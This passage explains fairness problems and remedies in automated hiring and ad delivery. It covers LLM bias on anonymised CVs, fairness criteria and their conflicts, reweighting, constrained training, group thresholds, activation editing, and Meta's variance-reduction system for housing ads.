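A general-purpose language model can bring associations from its training text even if it has never seen an employer's past decisions. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these associations affect how models judge CVs that contain no names. They collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore and generated one neutral CV for each. They then made 40 versions of each CV by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. With the neutral originals, this gave 4,100 CVs. The 41 CVs for each job had identical qualifications and work history, and no job required a particular language.

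The models that the researchers asked to guess ethnicity from CVs had macro-F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997. For gender, the range was 0.911 to 0.980. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each group, and 1 is perfect. For the Malay group, for example, F1 combines the share of CVs labelled Malay that really have Malay markers with the share of Malay-marked CVs that the model identifies.

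The researchers then had 18 models assess the CVs in two settings. In the first, a model chose between a marked CV and the neutral one for the same job. Win rates for the best and worst of the eight groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. In the second, the model scored each CV separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The gap between groups averaged 6.3 points. In both settings, CVs with Chinese and Caucasian markers tended to rank highest, and those with Malay and Indian markers lowest. Averaged over the two settings, the gap ranged from 3.1 points for one model to 12 for another, so the choice of model affects how fair the system is.

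Some markers, such as a robotics club, might be relevant to the job because they could suggest technical skill. The researchers therefore ran direct comparisons on four models, using CVs that differed from the neutral version only in the line listing languages. The version with Chinese-associated languages had the highest win rate on all four models. The gap between the best and worst language groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points, so the languages line alone affected the result, even though no job description required it.

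Tan and colleagues also removed the markers step by step. With only languages left, Gemini 3 Flash still identified ethnicity almost perfectly. When they removed languages too, leaving no markers, its macro-F1 fell to 0.130. Languages alone are therefore enough to reveal ethnicity. The result doesn't show that deleting only languages would hide it, because a CV that mentions volunteering at a mosque would still give a strong clue. The test also did not measure whom the model would select.

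The CVs are synthetic and their markers deliberately stereotyped, so the gaps measure how models react to strong cues, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring. Cues in real CVs may be weaker, but they also appear in schools, employers and awards that a recruiter needs to know about. For most jobs, the screening service could safely drop hobbies and volunteering. Where a job requires a language, the service could tell the model only whether the applicant speaks it.

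### Changing what people see before they decide

The same idea applies to human decision-makers. Until 2018, hosts on the rental platform Airbnb could see a guest's photo before accepting a booking. The company then began to show it only afterwards. According to *A six-year update on Airbnb's work to fight discrimination* (2022), this change narrowed the gap in booking success between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as White by less than half a percentage point, about a fifth of the gap at the time.

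One likely reason for the small effect is that hosts could still see first names, which are a proxy for race. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Airbnb began a two-year trial in Oregon in which hosts saw only a guest's initials until they confirmed the booking. The trial followed a settlement with three African American women who had sued the company. Airbnb's later update on its work against discrimination does not include results from the trial.

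Changes to the booking process coincided with a larger improvement. In 2021, Black guests succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts and White guests in 94.1%. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that by 2023 the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%, narrowing the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The company attributes part of the improvement to wider access to Instant Book, which lets a guest book without the host's approval, whereas hiding a photo only removes one cue from the host's decision. It attributes another part to clearer displays of pending requests, which reduced the number that hosts left unanswered.

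This is a before-and-after comparison by the company itself, so other changes may have contributed. The improvement also looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. In 2021, booking attempts failed 8.6% of the time for Black guests and 5.9% for White guests, which is 46% more often. In 2023 the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, so Black guests' attempts still failed 37% more often. Much of the gain came from making booking easier for everyone.

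Replacing a person's judgement with a rule can also reintroduce proxies. Some Airbnb hosts allowed Instant Book only for guests whose past hosts had all recommended them. Airbnb found that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews than White and Asian guests, so it broadened what counts as a good record and made it easier for guests to collect reviews. An employer who replaces a recruiter's first look with a fixed requirement should likewise check who can meet it.

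Giving decision-makers more information doesn't reliably correct a poor score either. In the health programme, doctors received details from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and Obermeyer and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

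### Testing the inputs and the target

Ceccon and colleagues measure how much the permitted inputs reveal about the protected attribute by training a separate model to predict it from them. They report this model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the inputs identify the group perfectly. In the example above, society membership alone has an AUC of 0.85, so the hiring model should not be called blind to group. To run this test, the employer needs to know the protected attribute for at least a sample of applicants. A low AUC is reassuring only if the test model is good at finding patterns, which for CVs means using a capable language model.

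A high AUC shows that the scoring model could infer the attribute, but not whether it does so when scoring. Comparing its scores for matched pairs of CVs that differ in one marker can show whether it uses that marker. If the scores don't change, the marker can stay.

Testing the prediction target requires a better measure of the true outcome, at least for a sample. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats the difference between the outcome people care about and the label in the data as a question of validity, meaning whether a measure captures what its users intend. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than equally healthy White patients, so a diagnosis is an imperfect sign of disease. When checked against a measure that also counts blood tests, the model's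 risk scores were wrong to different degrees for different groups, even though race was an input.

An employer could run a similar check with a work test, marked by people who don't know the applicants' names or scores. The test should include applicants the service would reject, because testing only people already hired can't show whom it wrongly rejected. Suppose the service scores 100 applicants from each group between 60 and 70, and 40 from group A and 55 from group B pass the work test. The same score understates group B's ability, and the target the model predicts is a likely cause. With samples of this size, a gap under about 14 percentage points could easily be chance, so a small pilot can detect only a large fault.

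If the target fails this check, the employer should replace it first, because any method that learns from it will inherit its error. If the target is sound and swapping markers doesn't change the scores, these design choices may be enough for the scoring step. The problem is harder when the target is sound but the scores still shift because of clues in the work history, since the service can't delete those clues without losing information it needs. The employer then has to change the model or how its scores become decisions.

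## Making a model fairer with algorithms

To make a model fairer, an engineer needs a numerical goal, such as equal false negative rates. Each fairness criterion supplies one, but when base rates differ between groups, no realistic model can meet every criterion. The employer therefore has to choose one before choosing a method.

### Why the criteria conflict

Simple counting shows the conflict. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p, so that pN of them are suitable. If FNR is the false negative rate, the service advances pN × (1 − FNR) suitable people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of advanced applicants who are suitable. For every suitable person it advances, the service then also advances (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people. With a PPV of 0.8, that is one unsuitable person for every four suitable ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of unsuitable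 people who advance. Dividing by all (1 − p)N unsuitable applicants gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the screening service has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. In group A, where the base rate is 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In group B, where the base rate is 0.2, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. An unsuitable applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to reach the recruiter as one from group B. The employer could equalize these rates by advancing 12 more unsuitable people for every 100 applicants from group B. But then only 16 of the 32 people advanced from that group would be suitable, so predictive parity would fail. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never advances an unsuitable person.

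Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate.

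Mathematics can't show which criterion matters most. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". But the identity allows two of the three rates to be equal across groups, as PPV and FNR are in the hiring example. An employer mainly worried about rejecting suitable people can ask only for equal false negative rates, known as equality of opportunity. Demographic parity is harder to justify when the base rates are accurate, since even a perfect model would advance 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

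### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts during training. In an example from *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011), four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants succeeded. If sex and success were unrelated, successful men would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the data. They actually make up 0.40, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The same calculation gives the other weights.

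| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, the acceptance rate is three in five for both men and women. Training then penalises a mistake about an accepted woman twice as heavily as one about an accepted man. If the training method can't use weights, the engineer can duplicate and drop cases until there are three accepted men, two rejected men, three accepted women and two rejected women. Kamiran and Calders reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy by choosing borderline cases to duplicate and drop.

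Reweighting can also remove the effect of a proxy. In the earlier example of the professional society, the model predicted success for 33% of members and 55% of non-members. The same formula weights shortlisted applicants at 0.75 in group A and 1.5 in group B, and rejected applicants at 1.375 in group A and about 0.79 in group B. The weighted success rate is 45% for both members and non-members, so membership no longer helps the model predict success. The correction is complete because the recruiters treated members and non-members of the same group alike. If they had also penalised membership itself, some of the effect would remain.

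Reweighting does harm when the difference between groups is real and the data record it accurately. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated a medical prediction task with known true outcomes. In one version, a minority making up 20% of the population had a condition more often than the majority, 13.5% against 10%. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

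Ionescu and colleagues explain that these weights push a model towards demographic parity even when the user wants equal error rates. For equal error rates, *FairBalance* (2021) proposes weighting each person by the size of their group divided by the number of its members with the same outcome. In the example of ten applicants, each accepted man would get a weight of 5/4 = 1.25 and the one rejected man 5/1 = 5. Acceptances and rejections then carry equal total weight within each sex. Engineers who use a ready-made reweighting tool should therefore check which fairness criterion its formula serves.

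### Constrained training

Reweighting sets the weights before training, whereas constrained training adjusts them in response to the model's errors. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version of constrained training, which turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems that penalize some mistakes more than others.

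Suppose the first model misses 10% of suitable applicants in group A and 30% in group B. The procedure increases the penalty for missing a suitable applicant from group B, reduces it for group A and trains a second model. If that model misses 14% and 23%, the procedure adjusts the penalties further in the same direction. It repeats these steps until the gap is within a limit that the engineer has set.

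The main version of the method combines models from several rounds and picks one at random for each decision. Two identical CVs could therefore get different results, which would be hard to explain to a rejected applicant. A simpler version tries a range of penalties for errors and keeps the best single model.

Agarwal and colleagues' method works with any type of classifier and many definitions of fairness, but it balances accuracy against only one definition at a time. It also needs the protected attribute during training. They left open how to train without that attribute and how to balance several definitions at once.

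### Group-specific thresholds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, keep the scores unchanged and calculate a separate cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the effect with a worked example in which the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and a given score means the same probability of a positive outcome in both.

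| | Group A, cut-off 0.50 | Group B, cut-off 0.50 | Group B, cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| False negative rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |

With a common cut-off, the model misses more than half of the people in group B who have the outcome. Lowering that group's cut-off to 0.30 brings both error rates close to group A's, but the identity implies that group B's PPV falls from 68.5% to about 54%. In hiring, among 1,000 applicants from group B, the service would find about 220 of the 300 suitable people instead of 142, but it would also advance about 188 unsuitable people instead of 65.

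Each cut-off determines both error rates, so one cut-off per group can equalize one rate but not always both. The example works because the score separates the two outcomes about equally well in each group. If the score worked better for group A, the employer would have to make some of that group's decisions at random to raise its error rates to group B's. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) shows a case in which tolerating a gap of 5 percentage points makes the random decisions unnecessary. Requiring only equal false negative rates also largely avoids the need for them.

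### Access, data and legal permission

| | Reweighting | Constrained training | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | One training run, with weights or resampled data | Repeated training, with adjustable costs for errors | The scores only |
| Data | Past outcomes and protected attributes | Past outcomes and protected attributes | Scores, outcomes and protected attributes for a test sample |
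| Protected attribute of each new applicant | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Main legal question | May the employer use protected attributes in training? | May the employer use protected attributes in training? | May the employer treat equal scores differently? |

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standard descriptions of bias-reduction methods, notes that reweighting is useful only if the model can take the weights into account. An employer that rents a language model over the internet usually can't retrain it with these weights. The employer can still calculate thresholds, because this requires only the model's scores.

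Using different thresholds for different groups raises the most serious legal problem, however. Suppose the employer sets the cut-off at 70 for group A and 64 for group B. The applicant who scored 66 now meets the recruiter if they are in group B but is rejected if they are in group A. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer there would need legal advice before using the method.

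Statistical accuracy doesn't necessarily justify treating groups differently. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, although male drivers had more accidents. They add that deleting the protected attribute may not satisfy the law. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, for example, covers less favourable treatment based on a characteristic that people of one sex generally have. In their view, an organisation with discriminatory records can't lawfully train an ordinary model on them and use its predictions.

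With reweighting and constrained training, the service scores new applicants by the same rules whatever their group. That makes these methods easier to defend than separate cut-offs, but the employer still needs permission to collect protected attributes and use them in training.

### The large comparison of methods

After 2016, researchers proposed hundreds of more complex methods and claimed that many of them were better than thresholds. Cruz and Hardt tested that claim by training 11,000 models on six datasets. Their main tests used US census survey data to predict five outcomes, such as income, employment and health insurance coverage, with race as the protected attribute. They compared 20 combinations of training algorithm and fairness method, including Agarwal and colleagues' method.

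Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two faults. A new method often started from a more accurate model, so its advantage might have had nothing to do with fairness. Researchers also usually required group thresholds to make error rates exactly equal across groups, while allowing the competing method a small gap. To correct for both faults, Cruz and Hardt first removed the effect of each fairness method by choosing the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, a step they call unprocessing, which showed how accurate the underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and calculated thresholds for each permitted gap in error rates.

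That one model, with different thresholds, matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. This approach also took little computing time, whereas the main method by Agarwal and colleagues took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on. One explanation from the theory is that building fairness into training adds little when scores already reflect nearly everything the data can reveal about the outcome.

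The finding covers only error-rate parity and data in tables. Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images, so their result doesn't show that thresholds are the best choice for a language model reading CVs. It also doesn't help an employer who is not allowed to use group-specific cut-offs and must choose among other methods, which did no better in this test but may be lawful.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

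Kamiran and Calders describe a trade-off in which a model can generally be more accurate if it is allowed to discriminate more. If the scores are fixed and a cut-off already gives the fewest possible errors in a group, moving it to meet a fairness goal can't improve accuracy. In the example of the two cut-offs for group B, the group's overall accuracy falls from about 78% to 73%.

A fairer model isn't always less accurate. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, some models trained with fairness methods were more accurate on new data than the ordinary models. On three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Possible explanations include the extra computing these methods use and better learning about small groups. In these cases, a better model was available than the one the engineer had started with.

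A measured loss of accuracy may also not be real if the recorded outcomes are biased. The biased recruiters in the earlier example wrongly rejected 40 of 200 applicants. A model that reproduces their decisions scores 100% for accuracy, while a model that classifies every applicant correctly differs from them in those 40 cases and scores 80%. An employer who picked the model that best matched past decisions would choose the worse one.

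Even when the labels are correct, overall accuracy is a poor measure of the harm done by a fairness adjustment. The adjustment can change who is affected by errors without changing the total number of errors, as the missed cases in the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues show. The employer should compare both error rates in each group before and after any change.

### When anti-bias instructions fail

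The usual way to correct a rented language model is to tell it not to discriminate. This is a design-level safeguard and the obvious alternative to changing the model, and researchers have compared the two. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns that indicated race and sex, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on equal opportunity.

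The instructions seemed to work with simple prompts, and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

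Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the prompt included details about Meta, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short justification first, but returned when the prompt specified highly selective hiring. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size. Testing the instruction alone therefore gives little assurance. The employer has to test the exact prompt it will use and retest it after every edit.

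Later work supports this conclusion. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on CVs in the standard Japanese format and found a bias in favour of women. Explicitly telling the models to disregard gender did not reduce the bias in any of them, but removing the name almost eliminated it. The salary test by Keita and colleagues assigned models two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with formal fairness training. Compared with the recruiter role, the expert role widened the gap in favour of men in some models and narrowed it in others.

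Instructions sometimes help. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glazko and others in which instructions reduced bias against disabled applicants. But an instruction that worked for one model, attribute and prompt may not work for another.

### Editing the model's internals

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information that the instructions told the models to ignore. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. For example, moving an activation one way along a direction might make it more typical of text about men, and moving it the other way might make it more typical of text about women. Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral point along that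 direction.

1. Run the model on example texts that differ in race or sex, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's to find the direction. Scale each number by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole direction to length 1.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along the direction, and take the midpoint as neutral.
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation along the direction until it reaches the midpoint.

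For one attribute, the edited activation is v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the activation, u is the direction, b is the midpoint, and v·u is how far v lies along u.

In an invented example, activations have two numbers instead of thousands, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint is 2. A man's CV produces the activation (5, 5), which lies 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along the direction. This is 5 past the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves (2, 1). The same CV with a woman's name produces (−1, −3), which lies at −3, 5 short of the midpoint. The edit adds (3, 4) and also gives (2, 1), so the model then uses identical numbers for both candidates. In a real model, the two activations also differ in other ways, so some of the difference can remain.

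Karvonen and Marks made this edit in four open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to below 1. They found the directions using invented scenarios rather than the test CVs, so the edit worked on text unlike the examples used to derive it. It also reduced bias when a college affiliation, rather than a name, suggested the candidate's race.

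An earlier, related technique was less effective. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) used it to remove only about half of the racial bias from two smaller models, and that it transferred poorly to new prompts. The type of edit also matters, because deleting the direction completely, instead of moving activations to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

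To measure any loss in performance, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They also recorded the share of candidates each model accepted with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
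| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability is small for three models and noticeable for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can hardly explain a rise of 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower group's rate would lift the average by only 6 points. The edit probably changed other parts of the model's judgement too.

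An employer who makes this edit would have to reset the cut-off and check that the model still recognises good candidates. The pairs of stronger and weaker CVs that Castleman and colleagues built could be used for this check, but MMLU could not. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so the employer can make it in an open model on its own computers, but only the developer can make it in a commercial model such as GPT-4o.

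### Which way the bias runs

An engineer who corrects a bias needs to know its direction, which can change from one model to another. Gao and colleagues measured a 2.12-point preference for White-associated names in GPT-3.5-turbo, somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Of the 13 later models in their audit, nine showed a statistically detectable preference for Black-associated names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were weak enough to be chance, given the number of models tested.

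Gao and colleagues suggest that training meant to make models behave well pushed them from one bias to its opposite. OpenAI's models fit this account, as GPT-4o-mini from 2024 favored Black-associated names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini from 2026 showed no clear gap. But only one model in the audit dates from 2023, so the evidence for a general reversal is weak. Age also isn't the only factor, since of two Llama models from the same year, the smaller had a gap of 3.01 points and the larger had none.

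Castleman and colleagues found a similar tendency with a different test. When models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they generally picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The salary estimates collected by Keita and colleagues, by contrast, favoured men. The studies used different models, CVs and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that measuring a model's bias takes several kinds of question. An employer that assumed a model was biased against women and lowered the cut-off for women might therefore widen the gap between men and women.

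### When only individual decisions change

A model with no average gap between groups can still treat people differently because of their names. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, which covered 24,024 pairs, GPT-oss-120b accepted only the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 1,421. The acceptance rates differed by just 0.16 percentage points, but the answer changed with the name in 2,803 pairs, or almost 12%. Some of these changes may be random, because language models don't always give the same answer twice, even with settings meant to ensure it.

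In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs, changing only the applicant's name. They ran each request twice to separate random variation from the effect of the name. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same. The sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job varied more when the name changed than when the researchers repeated the request, but no group consistently benefited. In a simulated hiring process, these differences in wording changed decisions.

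Group thresholds, reweighting and constrained training for group parity can't correct this, because there is no difference between the groups to remove. If the name alone causes the changes, the direct remedy is to remove it before scoring, so that both versions of the CV are identical. Any proxies in the rest of the CV can still affect the score.

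## Checking that the whole system is fair

An employer that makes its scoring model fair has dealt with only one step of hiring. People first have to learn about the job, often from an online advertisement, and a recruiter has to open the application after the model scores it. Each step can be fair on its own while the whole process favours one group.

### How fair parts form an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove this in *Fairness Under Composition* for individual fairness, a standard that compares people instead of group averages. The standard uses a measure, between 0 and 1, of how much two people differ in ways that matter for a task such as advertising a job. A system is individually fair if any two people's chances of a favourable outcome differ by no more than this measure. Two equally suitable people must therefore have equal chances.

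Suppose Ana and Ben are equally suited to a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its ad with probability 0.5. The web page has room for one ad, and a seller of household goods wants the same space. The seller bids for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.2, because Ana is likelier to buy. That is fair by the seller's own measure. The seller also pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Ana sees the job ad only if the seller stays out and the employer bids:

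(1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20

For Ben the result is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40. He is twice as likely to see the job ad, although neither advertiser treated the two of them unfairly.

The theorem covers any two tasks for which people differ at all, and any rule for choosing a winner when both advertisers bid, even a coin toss. In every such case, there are two classifiers that are each fair alone but unfair when combined. The theorem doesn't show that every pair of fair classifiers has this problem, but Dwork and Ilvento expect it to be common. They cite field research in which an ad intended to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some groups' attention.

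Their repair, RandomizeThenClassify, draws one advertiser at random and lets only that advertiser decide. If both advertisers are equally likely to be drawn, Ana and Ben each see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The draw multiplies everyone's chance for a given task by the same probability, so gaps between people can only shrink. This change to the system's design restores fairness without requiring either advertiser to change how it bids or know anything about the other.

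The draw leaves more ad space unused. Ana now sees one of the two ads 55% of the time, down from 80%, and Ben sees one 35% of the time, down from 60%. The platform can weight the draw, but this reduces the reach of the advertiser it picks less often. If it picks the employer 80% of the time, Ana and Ben each see the job ad 40% of the time, but the seller's chance of reaching Ana drops from 60% to 12%.

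Similarly, a group fairness criterion can hold at each employer but fail across employers. Suppose two employers each shortlist 75% of group A and 75% of group B. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance at each employer, while half of group A are certain to be shortlisted by both and the other half have a 50% chance at each. Someone who applies to both usually needs only one success, and 93.75% of group B get at least one, compared with 87.5% of group A.

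A correction aimed at a group's average can miss the people who most need it. An employer whose job ad reaches too few women might bid more to show it to women in general. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the ad could then reach women for whom few advertisers compete but still not reach new mothers, for whom sellers of household goods bid the most. The figures for women and men would match even though new mothers still didn't see the ad, and the employer probably has no data on who is a mother. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately can't establish whether a system is fair.

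### Meta's two settlements

Meta, which owns Facebook, has tried to make its advertising system fairer by changing both its algorithms and its system design. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, the company stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit choose an audience by age, sex or postcode. This was a safeguard in the system's design, because it removed targeting options without changing the algorithm that decides who sees each ad.

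Targeting determines who may see an ad, and the delivery algorithm then picks who does. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier audits that found delivery skewed by race and sex even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral. A 2022 audit by Sapiezynski and others found that, despite the measures in the 2019 settlement, bias also persisted in Special Ad Audiences, a tool that finds users similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

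In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing ads. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the suit as the government's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The two sides had already agreed to settle, with Meta denying liability. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, stopped using the Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads and developed a Variance Reduction System to even out ad delivery.

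The new system works through the auction that Meta runs whenever it can show a user an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

Meta usually sets the bid for the advertiser. While a housing ad runs, the system repeatedly compares the mix of people who have seen it with the mix of people who could have, and raises or lowers its bids to close the gap between them. The system does not receive any individual viewer's race or sex, but Meta measures the gap using users' stated sex and an estimate of their race from surname and postcode. This is an algorithm-level method because it changes how scores become decisions.

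The measure of the gap is called variance, though it differs from the statistical quantity of that name:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Both shares count impressions, where one impression is a single showing of an ad to a user. The delivered share is a group's share of this ad's impressions. The eligible share is the group's share of all impressions, from any advertiser, received in the past 30 days by users who fit the ad's targeting. Suppose the eligible shares are 42% Black and 58% White, and 62% of the ad's impressions go to Black users and 38% to White users. The variance is then ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 20%, so Meta would have to move a fifth of the impressions from Black users to White users to match the eligible shares.

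Under the settlement, Meta agreed to targets for housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions: a variance of 10% or less by sex in 91.7% of ads, and by estimated race in 81%. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024. The U.S. government told the court in a letter that the settlement's term ends on 27 June 2026.

### What the external test found

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran two versions of each of six ads, which were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. One version carried the housing label, which switches the system on, and the other did not. They used three separate audiences and tested for race and sex separately, which made 36 pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

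For race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, variance was lower even without the system, at under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

The size of the racial improvement depends on an estimate of the eligible audience's racial makeup, which outsiders can't see. Imana and colleagues based this estimate on the average delivery of the ads that had the system switched on. This could exaggerate the improvement, because those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. A separate check makes the result more convincing. About 43% of the people Meta matched to the researchers' uploaded lists were Black, close to the estimate of 42% for the eligible audience.

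The system achieved this balance, but it reduced mean reach (the number of different people who saw an ad) by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02% on average. Meta passed the cost of compliance on to advertisers.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tried the hair product ad under each label. About 43–44% of the users who saw it were Black when it ran as a housing ad. When it ran as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the system, and variance stayed above 10%. The evidence is thin because they tested only one ad on three audiences, but an employer recruiting through Facebook shouldn't assume that a job ad gets the same correction as a housing ad.

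### Levelling down and other gaps in the metric

Levelling down means making groups more equal by giving the better-off group less, without giving the worse-off group more. If an ad that reached 600 Black and 400 White users reaches 380 of each after a correction, the disparity is gone, but the ad reaches fewer people in both groups. Imana and colleagues found a milder version of this in four of their six comparisons for the hair product ad, where the system reduced reach in both groups. The settlement allows this because its targets cover only the balance of impressions and set no minimum total.

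The screening service could level down in the same way. If it rejects 20% of suitable applicants in group A and 40% in group B, it can equalise the false negative rates by rejecting 40% in both groups.

Counting impressions instead of people can also hide a skewed audience. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the impressions are split evenly by sex. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Up to 19% of the larger housing ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, so Meta could meet the target even if the ads over the limit were the very largest. To estimate what share of impressions those ads could account for, Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. The terms permit Meta to leave out the largest ads, but the study doesn't show that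 it did.

Meta gave Guidehouse the impressions and variance of each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, so Guidehouse could check whether the ads over the limit were mostly large ones, as Imana and colleagues recommend. Guidehouse would find it much harder to notice levelling down or repeated showings to the same people, because Meta's reports left out costs and the number of people each ad reached, and Guidehouse ran no test ads.

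### Splitting the budget instead

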